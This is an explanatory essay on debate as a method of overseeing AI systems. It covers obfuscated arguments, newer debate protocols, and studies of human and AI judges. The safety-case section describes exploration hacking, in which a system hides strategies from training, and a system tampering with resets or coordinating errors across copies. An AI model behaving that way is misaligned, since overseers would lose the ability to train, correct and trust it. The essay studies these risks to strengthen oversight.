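In the 2018 proposal, a dishonest debater loses because the honest one finds the flaw in his argument. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested whether human debaters could find such flaws. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that dishonest debaters often avoided losing. The team traced many of these cases to loose rules, which it tightened, but none of the changes solved the problem of arguments too large to refute. Researchers have since designed several debate protocols to deal with it.

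### Physics debates between people

Human experts stood in for powerful AI systems. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a question, another defended a clearly worse answer, and a judge who knew less about the subject had to choose. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful reasoning but little mathematics. In one, the reader must work out whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

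At first the debaters exchanged short messages, but this didn't work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and kept returning to the most convincing part of their case. When an honest debater asked what would happen if an iceberg's density varied, her rival asked what she meant and then asked her a new question. Judges found it hard to track which objections a debater had answered.

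The team then gave the debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters simultaneously present an argument of two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and object to parts of each other's argument. A debater must concede or challenge each objection. The next round deals with only one challenged objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Both debaters have to build a case as well as attack one, because honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only criticise their rival's misleading case. The team also let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, so that the rules had to work under bad conditions.

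Tying debaters to single claims exposed another trick. One debater argued that an iceberg in a tub displaces more water when its trapped air escapes, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water, but the ice and air together do not. If his rival challenged the claim about displacement, he could say he meant the ice alone, and if she challenged the overflow, he could say he meant the ice and air together. Aristotle's argument that evils are good relies on the same kind of ambiguity.

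The team's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask this copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument was attacked afterwards, so it can't choose its answer to suit the attack. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, three of them up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If the copy says that "between" excludes 5, the second range contains only one prime, and if it says that 5 is included, the debater has counted 5 twice. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

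Nobody can copy a person, so in human debates a teammate who has read only as far as the disputed statement can answer in place of a copy. In the idealised theory, where debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the class of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe several further tricks and the rules they added against them:

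| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| Every claim is true, but together they give a false impression. | The debaters may also argue about whether the claims support the answer. |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question, so the debate never ends. | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points. |
| A debater knows that two claims can't both be true, but not which one is false. | Debaters state how likely a claim is if the earlier ones are true. |
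| A debater exaggerates how certain a claim is. | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for wins. |

The last rule corrects a flaw in counting wins. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater looks better whenever the claim turns out true, so he wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual result. Compared with the honest debater, the dishonest one then gains about 0.02 points in each of the 98 cases but loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, which leaves him nearly nine points behind.

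### One false step among a thousand

None of these rules helps when the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw is. An obfuscated argument is a false argument with so many steps that no one can find the faulty one in a reasonable time. Both debaters may know that its conclusion is false, but even the one who built it may be unable to find the error.

Barnes and Christiano show how a debater can use elementary logic to hide the error in an argument. Suppose he wants to defend a false claim F. He picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A then F". An "if" statement in logic is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, "if A then F" is false when A is true. If A is false, the error is in A itself. Nobody can tell which of the two steps is wrong without knowing whether A is true.

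He can split each step again. To support a claim X, he picks another toss-up, B, and asserts "if B then X" and "if (if B then X) then X". Both are true when X is true, but when X is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. Each round of splitting therefore doubles the number of steps but leaves only one false step. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps, of which 1,023 are true.

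Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, and the honest debater knows that one is false but not which. She can only say that each step has a 99.9% chance of being true. If the rules require her to point to the error, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

Now suppose another debater has a sound argument with 1,024 steps, and a dishonest critic insists that it contains an error somewhere. The judge checks 100 steps and finds no error. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or obfuscated, they should now think there is only a 53% chance that it is sound. Changing the burden of proof doesn't solve this. If an argument stands until someone finds a flaw, the obfuscator wins, but if a general suspicion is enough to defeat it, the critic can defeat any long argument.

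Barnes and Christiano also give the example of RSA-2048, a very large number that a standard test shows isn't prime. A dishonest debater could still claim that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. To know which claim is false, the honest debater would have to know something about the factors, which are extremely hard to find. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the test, so that her opponent's failure to find a mistake in the test would count for more than her failure to find a factor.

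In the physics debates, the researchers found no such difference. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. An experienced physicist might sense that an argument takes a needlessly messy approach, but this is hard to prove to someone who hasn't solved many similar problems. The honest arguments were also long. In one, the judge had to distinguish between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%, which was the debaters' largest disagreement over any final step.

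This evidence comes from a small group of debaters and one kind of question, and the team didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. The idea also wasn't new. Irving and others had raised it years earlier. But in the experiments people produced such arguments in ordinary language, which made the idea hard to dismiss as a mathematical curiosity.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted when the argument is either small enough for a debater to find a single flaw or robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many flaws. Later protocols have developed both possibilities.

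### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes the first approach. The Proponent writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. The Opponent examines every step and points to a faulty one, and the judge checks only that step. The Proponent therefore can't hide an error in the length of a 1,024-step argument. The method is "doubly efficient" because it keeps the work manageable for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater has the advantage even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

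This is simple if every step has a definite answer, but people often disagree about matters of judgment. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the plan is to combine the results of all the studies without clear flaws. Some raters may call a particular study flawed while others don't. The protocol therefore treats each human judgment as a random event with some probability of "yes". The Proponent claims that following the plan would lead to the answer "yes" at least two-thirds of the time, and the players go through the plan like this:

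1. The Proponent states the probability that the next step gives "yes", in view of the results so far.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
3. If the result is no greater than the stated probability, they record "yes" for this step. Otherwise they record "no".
4. The Opponent may stop the debate and dispute the stated probability. If she doesn't, they go on to the next step.
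5. If she does, the judge puts the disputed question to many raters. She wins if the share who say "yes" is too far from the Proponent's figure, and he wins if it is close enough.
6. If she never stops the debate, the last recorded result decides it.

For example, the Proponent says that 75% of raters would find a study clearly flawed. The debaters supply 0.62 and 0.81, which add up to 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. This is below 0.75, so they record that the study is flawed and leave it out. If the Opponent picks her number at random without knowing the Proponent's, every result between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so he can't steer the result through his choice of number.

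The shared random number also solves a problem in the 2018 proposal, where the Proponent could claim that a simulated coin came up heads a hundred times in a row. The Proponent must give each toss a 50% chance of heads, and he no longer chooses the result.

### How many judgments a dispute needs

A Proponent could still misstate every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect. Whether this matters depends on how the plan combines its steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the plan's sensitivity to such changes with a Lipschitz constant K. If the probability of "yes" on every human question changes by at most δ, the probability that the whole plan gives "yes" must change by less than K × δ.

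Suppose a plan asks 100 questions and gives "yes" only if every answer is "yes". If each answer has a 99.9% chance of being "yes", the plan gives "yes" about 90% of the time. If each chance falls by one percentage point, to 98.9%, the figure drops to 33%. That one-point change moves the result by 57 points, so K must be more than 57. A plan that picks one of the 100 questions at random and returns its answer is much more stable, because the same change moves its result by at most one point.

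When the Opponent disputes a step, the judge needs

192 × d² × ln 100

judgments, where d is 150 × K, rounded up if necessary. For K = 1, d is 150 and the formula gives about 19.9 million. The number of steps in the plan doesn't appear in it, so a dispute in a plan with a thousand steps costs as much as one in a plan with a billion. But doubling K multiplies the cost by four, and for K = 10 it is about two billion.

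With these constants, debate saves no human work on plans of ordinary length, because someone who followed a thousand-step plan would make at most a thousand judgments each time. The constants are generous, though. When K is 1, the judge has to detect a difference of one part in 600 between the raters' share and the Proponent's figure, and about two million judgments would probably be enough for that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem in the proof language Lean, with somewhat different constants. The result matters mainly because it shows that the number of human judgments need not grow with the length of the argument.

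The honest side wins a debate with a probability of at least 60%, so one debate is weak evidence. If people run the debate 101 times and follow the majority, the result will be right about 98% of the time. "Right" here means matching what people would conclude by following the plan carefully, so if most raters share a mistake about what counts as a flawed study, the debate reproduces it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* adds that a debater can slant its stated probabilities within the tolerance and still win.

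A more basic limitation is that the Proponent has to write out the whole argument. An AI system may reach an answer by a short route that only it can follow. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a version that people can judge may be far too long for the system to produce. This is like requiring a programmer to document every line of code well enough to answer any possible criticism in advance. Debaters could save this work by expanding only the disputed parts, but they would then need to know which parts to expand, and obfuscated arguments would be a problem again.

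### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which the debaters expand only part of an argument, but the Opponent is no longer expected to find the flaw. The Proponent, called the prover, breaks his claim into smaller ones. The Opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The Proponent then picks one of these claims and says whether her probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither player can find a flaw, the Opponent wins.

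This lets the honest debater who faced the 1,024 steps give each one a 99.9% chance of being true and still deny the conclusion. The burden then moves to the dishonest Proponent, who must show that one of these probabilities is wrong. He can't, because he doesn't know where the error is either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- An honest Proponent can win against any Opponent if he can break the question into parts that he can solve and that support the answer in a stable way.
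- An honest Opponent can win on average against a dishonest Proponent, even if his argument is obfuscated or unstable, with computing power comparable to his.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims can't have a large effect on the original claim. The 1,024-step argument isn't stable. Lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99.9% is a small change, but it allows for a certain error somewhere among the 1,024 steps, and one error is enough to destroy the argument. A sound argument of the same form is unstable too. Its Proponent could object that each step's probability should be 100%, but people can rarely judge precisely enough to tell 100% from 99.9%.

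An argument is more robust when it combines overlapping evidence. For example, a programmer might offer many tests as evidence that some code works. Even if the Opponent doubts that any one test proves much, together they can make the claim likely, and misjudging one or two would hardly matter.

The protocol deliberately puts a burden on the Proponent, as Lorenzen's copying rule does, so his victory is more informative than his defeat. If he loses, his claim may be false, or it may be true but he can't find a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it safer to reject a true claim than to accept a false one, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. But the protocol could fail to establish many important truths if they depend on long arguments in which every step has to hold.

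The guarantee for the Opponent holds only on average over a collection of questions, so she may lose on some of them. It also assumes that the Proponent settles on a strategy first and the Opponent then adapts to it. The proof constructs her strategy by repeatedly playing the Proponent against himself, which requires his strategy to be fixed.

The paper's first version also had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using each claim's probability given certain other claims, but the proof needed each claim's probability on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the author list for the July 2026 revision.

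### Picking a claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published by Chen, Li, Xun and Brown-Cohen in October 2026, gives a simpler protocol for the same class of questions. The Proponent breaks his claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. If the Opponent shows that his conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these claims, the Proponent loses immediately. Otherwise she picks one at random, and he has to defend it in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim.

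Suppose the Proponent says that most of 99 published papers support some statistical assumption, and names 66 that he says do. If he is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of his 66 claims are false. An Opponent who picks one of the 66 at random, with no idea which are false, has at least a 17 in 66 chance of picking a false one, slightly better than one in four.

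If he names only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could overturn his majority, and her chance might be as low as one in 50. The rules therefore set a limit on sensitivity, written ρ. The Opponent gives each smaller claim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the claims that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each needs a weight of 1, and the total is 50. Under a limit of 4, the argument with 66 papers is acceptable and the one with 50 loses.

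The Opponent picks each claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the false claims have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so she picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The Proponent then has to defend a false claim in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After *d* rounds, the Opponent has caught him with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

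With a limit of 4 and three rounds, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie, but 293 independent debates would catch it at least 99% of the time. Each debate ends with one human judgment, so people would make at most 293 judgments. If every claim splits into 99 smaller ones, checking them all would take 99³, or 970,299, judgments.

The new protocol improves on prover–estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for every question instead of only on average, and honest play is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. The second property should make the debaters easier to train, since neither has to adapt to a particular rival.

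This approach requires many repetitions when arguments are sensitive or deep. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that this number is close to the lowest possible. If the sensitivity is 4 in each of three rounds, any method that is right 99% of the time needs at least 63 human judgments, even if an honest Opponent helps the judge as much as she can. The proof assumes that the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask for it, and that the final questions are all different.

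For the 1,024-step argument, this lower limit means the judge saves essentially nothing compared with checking every step. The conclusion depends on every step, so its sensitivity is 1,024. Presenting the argument as ten rounds of two claims each doesn't help, because the sensitivity is then 2 in each round and 2¹⁰ is again 1,024. To do better, a protocol would need to use information about how people reach their judgments, comparable to having the code of a computer program. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* considers this implausible for human judgment, though other ways around the limit may exist.

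### When the debaters know where to look

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more encouraging figure. It finds that for a question a million bits (yes-or-no symbols) long, it can be enough for a judge to read about 20 bits from the question and the debate.

The method uses a form of cross-examination in which the Proponent writes down the result of every step in a calculation and the Opponent gives the number of the step she thinks is wrong. In a calculation with about a million steps, this number takes 20 bits. The judge reads the number and three one-bit results, which are the result of that step and the two earlier results it depends on, for a total of 23 bits. Doubling the number of steps adds one bit to this total.

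The same method works when the calculation is itself the judging of a longer debate. The Proponent writes out what a careful judge would do, and the Opponent points to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that whatever a debate can decide efficiently, it can decide with a judge who reads very little. The number of bits the judge must read depends on how many steps the original judging takes. If it takes a million cubed steps, the judge must read 63 bits.

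The method is also provably close to optimal. A judge who reads 20 bits can follow at most about a million different paths, depending on the bits' values. If the answer can depend on any of a million input bits, a judge who reads far fewer than 20 could never reach some of them on any path. Letting the judge choose bits at random saves at most about three bits of reading.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the Opponent always knows which step is wrong. Ten bits are enough to tell the judge where the error is in the 1,024-step argument, but an Opponent with limited computing power may not be able to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list weaker debaters as an open problem. Their result suggests that reading time need not limit debate, at least when the debaters can find each other's errors.

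### What a safety case would still need

Even a perfect protocol helps only if training produces debaters who play it well. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues that sets out everything a developer would have to show. A safety case is an organised argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting.

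The setting is an AI company that uses a system for its own research. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
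3. This fraction stays small while the company uses the system.
4. With so few errors, the system can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim has the least support. Training can reinforce only the strategies a system tries, so a system could keep a good strategy from being reinforced by not trying it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. A debater might, for instance, never use a strong counterargument that it wants to hide from people. To test for this, the developer could freeze the Proponent and give the Opponent extra training. If the Proponent's score hardly fell, that would be some evidence that it hadn't been holding back. UK AISI lists several such ideas but says that nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee. Training might also settle on mediocre play without the system deliberately avoiding good strategies.

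The second claim has gained the most support since 2025. The sketch relied on a then-unpublished proof for prover–estimator debate. The corrected proof now exists, and the October 2026 protocol has a stronger one. But both protocols need stable arguments, and UK AISI left blank the space for evidence that arguments about real research questions are stable. Both also take human judgment as the standard, so they inherit any bias that most judges share. A Proponent might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and prover–estimator debate has no cross-examination to expose this.

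The company supports the third claim by continuing to hold debates about the system's answers and actions and training it on the results. This is fairly straightforward if the company updates the system often enough to correct any drift. It doesn't work where a single mistake could be disastrous, because the correction would come too late.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it would take to cause serious harm. Suppose the system takes 2,000 actions in a run, one in 1,000 is bad, and sabotaging the research would take ten bad actions. The average run then contains two bad actions, and if errors occur independently, fewer than one run in 20,000 contains ten or more. But a system that took no bad actions in 999 runs and only bad actions in the next would have the same average error rate. The company therefore also needs evidence that the system can't concentrate its errors in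 one run or coordinate them across several. Resetting the data centre makes coordination harder, but UK AISI acknowledges that a system might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might act alike without communicating because they come from the same model.

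## Debates about a text the judge cannot read: verified quotations

In Irving and colleagues' pixel experiment, debaters could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal. Researchers have since run similar experiments with short stories. Only the debaters read the story, so the judge has to rely on their claims about it and the passages they quote. Debaters may lie in their own words, but software checks each quotation against the story and marks the genuine ones. Neither side can then deny that a marked quotation appears in the story.

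Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words. Researchers like its science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, because judges are unlikely to have read them and can't guess the plot from general knowledge. The later experiments keep only hard questions, which readers with unlimited time answer correctly but most readers with 45 seconds get wrong. From each question's four answers, the researchers take the correct one and a wrong one that readers found tempting, and assign one to each debater. They call the debater with the correct answer honest and the other dishonest, although neither chose a side.

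### Short arguments that did not help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to argue for the answers. A writer had 500 characters and could include up to three extracts from the story. Writers earned ten cents each time a judge chose a correct answer they had argued for and fifty cents each time a judge chose a wrong one, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

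The 194 judges were online workers, who could look through the whole story but for only 90 seconds. They worked under three conditions at different times. The study reports accuracy separately for three groups of questions, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy across the three groups |
|---|---|
| The story | 62.5% to 70.2% |
| The story and the extracts | 72.3% to 74.0% |
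| The story, the extracts and the arguments | 67.7% to 71.7% |

The extracts helped, but the arguments didn't. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the judges who replied said they had come to distrust and ignore the arguments.

The writers in this study never answered each other, so the team ran a second study with rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired new writers to attack the existing arguments. They gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgment and let them decline to answer. Judges who saw only the story and extracts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. Those who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

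In both studies, the judges could search the story themselves instead of relying on the debate. The results show that short arguments add little to a quick look at the evidence, but are less informative about judges who can't look at it at all.

### Debates between people

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story completely from the judge. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations. The judge saw the quotations highlighted and listed in story order, could question the debaters, and decided when to end the debate.

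At the end, the judge gave a probability for each answer. The researchers scored these probabilities logarithmically, as Barnes and Christiano had scored debaters, and subtracted 0.05 for each extra round. The logarithm was base 2, so a judge who stopped at once and said 50% would score −1.

For comparison, the researchers also ran consultancies, in which a consultant had twice the space to defend an answer that was wrong half of the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two formats were equally good. The team added consultancies partway through data collection, which makes the comparison a little less clean. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so judges facing a consultant would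 have scored better on average by answering 50% immediately.

The team also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no clear difference in judges' accuracy between debates (78%) and consultancies (80%). GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer as a consultant but only 74% of the time when it defended a correct one.

The experiment doesn't isolate why debate helped here and not in 2022. Unlike the 2022 judges, these judges couldn't consult the story, and they could ask questions and prolong the debate. Hiding the story seems the more likely cause, since neither questions nor extra rounds improved accuracy in the next study.

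### AI debaters, and why persuasive ones helped

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for three rounds. In each round, each debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another model that hadn't read the story picked the most convincing. In the main test with people, 21 trained judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

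| Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The two studies used different questions, so comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing them between studies. An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging blind and reading the text. Human judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. In debates without judge questions, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and were right about 94% of those.

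Khan and colleagues then asked what happens as debaters get more persuasive. They measured persuasiveness by how often a debater won when it argued both sides of each question, a measure that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rate chess players. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

A debater can get better at arguing for wrong answers and still make the judge more accurate, as long as it improves more at arguing for correct ones. Suppose its rating is 100 points higher when it defends the correct answer than when it defends the wrong one. If it debates a copy of itself, the judge will be right 64% of the time. If better arguments then add 200 points to its rating on the correct side and 100 on the wrong side, the gap grows to 200 points and the judge will be right 76% of the time.

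The experiment used 20 debaters built from four models. As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones, and judges were more accurate when these debaters argued against copies of themselves. Consultants who became more persuasive improved most at defending wrong answers, and judges became less accurate.

The evidence from human judges is thinner. People reached less accurate verdicts with two lower-rated debaters, built on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with GPT-4 Turbo. But those two produced very similar results even though AI judges had rated them 139 points apart, so people and AI judges may find different things persuasive. It may also be slightly misleading to say that the stronger debaters were more "persuasive", because they used longer quotations and more of their quotations were genuine. A debater who is good at finding evidence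 will help a judge more than one who is merely eloquent.

These results are for 2023 models, and later work has mostly found the same trend. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, confirmed that stronger debaters make judges more accurate, but found a smaller effect. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the trend for debaters trained by playing against themselves.

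Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, wrote debating instructions in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and deception. In each of 20 generations, they dropped the half that won least often and had a model write variations on the rest. In one run, strategies' ratings correlated with the judge's accuracy at 0.89, though the strategies included a deliberately inept group, which probably inflated the correlation. In another run, rational strategies led most of the time, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. Two generations are too few to show a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that persuasion stays linked to truth however far it is optimised.

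### What a checked quotation settles

Khan and colleagues' software checks whether each quotation matches the story exactly, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It marks matching quotations as verified and all others as unverified. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations.

Without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. AI judges were less accurate with arguments alone than with both arguments and quotations, and most accurate with quotations alone. The arguments therefore helped the dishonest side more, which fits the 2022 finding that extracts were useful and arguments weren't.

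The check isn't perfect even as a test of wording. Suppose a story contains the line "Pashkov," said James, "lied." A debater could quote it as "Pashkov said James lied", which reverses the accusation, and the software would still find a match. AI judges also sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions.

A bigger limitation is that the match shows only that the words occur in the story. A character may be lying or joking when he says them, or a later scene may change their meaning. A debater could also start a quotation just after the words "I doubt that". The software can't detect this, so the judge depends on the other debater to quote the missing context.

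Michael and colleagues publish a debate and a consultancy on the same question that show how the two formats differ. In the story, "The Cool War", a Soviet spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cubans in Stockholm. The question is why he does it. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer with a genuine quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge was suspicious and asked what evidence someone might give for the other answer. The consultant quoted part of a sentence about the Cubans' arrest and said it would be a tough sell. The consultant had even quoted the passage where Pashkov pockets an invoice from the Cubans' table, but never mentioned what Pashkov did with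 it. The judge asked for the beginning and end of the story, received both, and chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, adding that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

In the debate, the dishonest debater used the same line, and the judge was at first 70% sure of the wrong answer. The honest debater had already quoted the Cubans' complaint that "a fat little Russian" had framed them, and now added the sentence in which Pashkov drops their invoice in a stolen car and a later report that someone had found it there. The judge ended 99% sure of the correct answer, noting that these passages came later in the story and that the other side hadn't contested them.

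The researchers picked this example because it shows debate working, so it isn't typical. The invoice doesn't quite prove the point, since Pashkov might have wanted both to frame the Cubans and to annoy the Americans. When two GPT-4 debaters argued about the same question, both quoted the line about a disturbance, but this didn't settle the dispute because one read it as Pashkov's motive and the other as a diversion that served his own plans.

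Quoting back works only if the honest debater finds the right passage. In Khan and colleagues' study, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to show with quotations. In consultancy, where nobody can quote back, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 74% of the mistaken verdicts.

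A quotation cannot prove that something is missing from the story. In one of Parrish and colleagues' examples, a writer claims that the masters of an alien ship are probably bounty hunters, and the other side replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The honest debater can only challenge the opponent to quote a passage that mentions them, and hope that the judge, like Glazer and Rubinstein's listener, draws the right conclusion if the opponent cannot.

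### Whether hiding a text is a fair test

A judge who hasn't read a story could understand it after an hour of reading, but people who supervise a more capable AI system may be unable to follow its reasoning however much time they have. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both acknowledge this limitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that future systems will probably also be more persuasive than their judges, a difference that withholding a text does not imitate.

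Hiding the text may also make debate look more effective than it is. A judge who knows nothing about a story will benefit from almost any genuine passage, even if the arguments are poor. Kenton and colleagues tested nine kinds of task, three of them with a hidden text. On those three, judges did better with a debate than without help, but no better than if they could read the text. On the other six, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Similarly, before Khan and colleagues settled on QuALITY, they had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten standard tests, and it did worse than a single model answering directly on all but one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also suggests that some of the QuALITY gains come from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

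Consultants also find evidence for the judge, so that alone can't explain why judges did better with debates. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters 3.5%, yet the judges of consultancies made more mistakes. Having an opponent must have helped in some other way. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed rival has had the chance to refute it and hasn't.

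Researchers make the consultant defend a wrong answer half of the time, which could make consultancy an easy format to beat. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the AI choose its answer. Judges believed a consultant just as readily when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. In debates, they rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also slightly more of the correct ones. This comparison matters outside the laboratory because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

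Hiding the text from the judge represents one part of the problem, since an AI system may have read far more than its supervisor could. But a debater can see a whole story at once. Finding the decisive passage in the entire scientific literature on a question would be much harder, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to that case.

The obvious alternative to hiding the text is to use a weaker AI model as the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that such a judge may be too weak to follow the arguments, which would make its verdicts mostly noise, and that the gap in ability between two AI models may not resemble the gap between people and a superhuman system. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* nonetheless uses AI judges that score lower than the debaters on general tests, along with human judges who aren't experts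 on the topic.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measures the gap more directly, by how much better the critic is than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution. In the three pairings where the critic was better at this, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the correct ones. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first objection. On the programming tasks, a good objection might name an input on which the program fails. Like a quotation, this gives the judge something specific to check, but the judge must be able to work out what the program does with that input.

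## Debates before human and AI judges who start out wrong

Judges seldom start a debate with an opinion about a story they have never read, but they often have opinions on other subjects, and these may be wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), María Victoria Carro and colleagues measured judges' beliefs before a debate and whether the debate corrected them.

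### A hundred questions on unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes, and wrote ten questions on each. Each topic has one true and one false general statement, and each question has two specific answers, one consistent with each statement. For supersonic flight, the true statement is that people have built aircraft that fly faster than sound, and the false one is that nobody has managed it reliably. One question is about American policy in the 1970s. The true answer is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false answer is that it paid for exploratory research and lost interest when the idea proved unworkable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to pick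 the false answer.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued each question. They spoke simultaneously for three turns of up to 100 words, and each had to stick to the general view behind its answer. In the debate about American policy, one pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while the other argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The researchers showed each debate in both orders, so that neither side always came first. For comparison, they ran consultancies with a single copy of the model.

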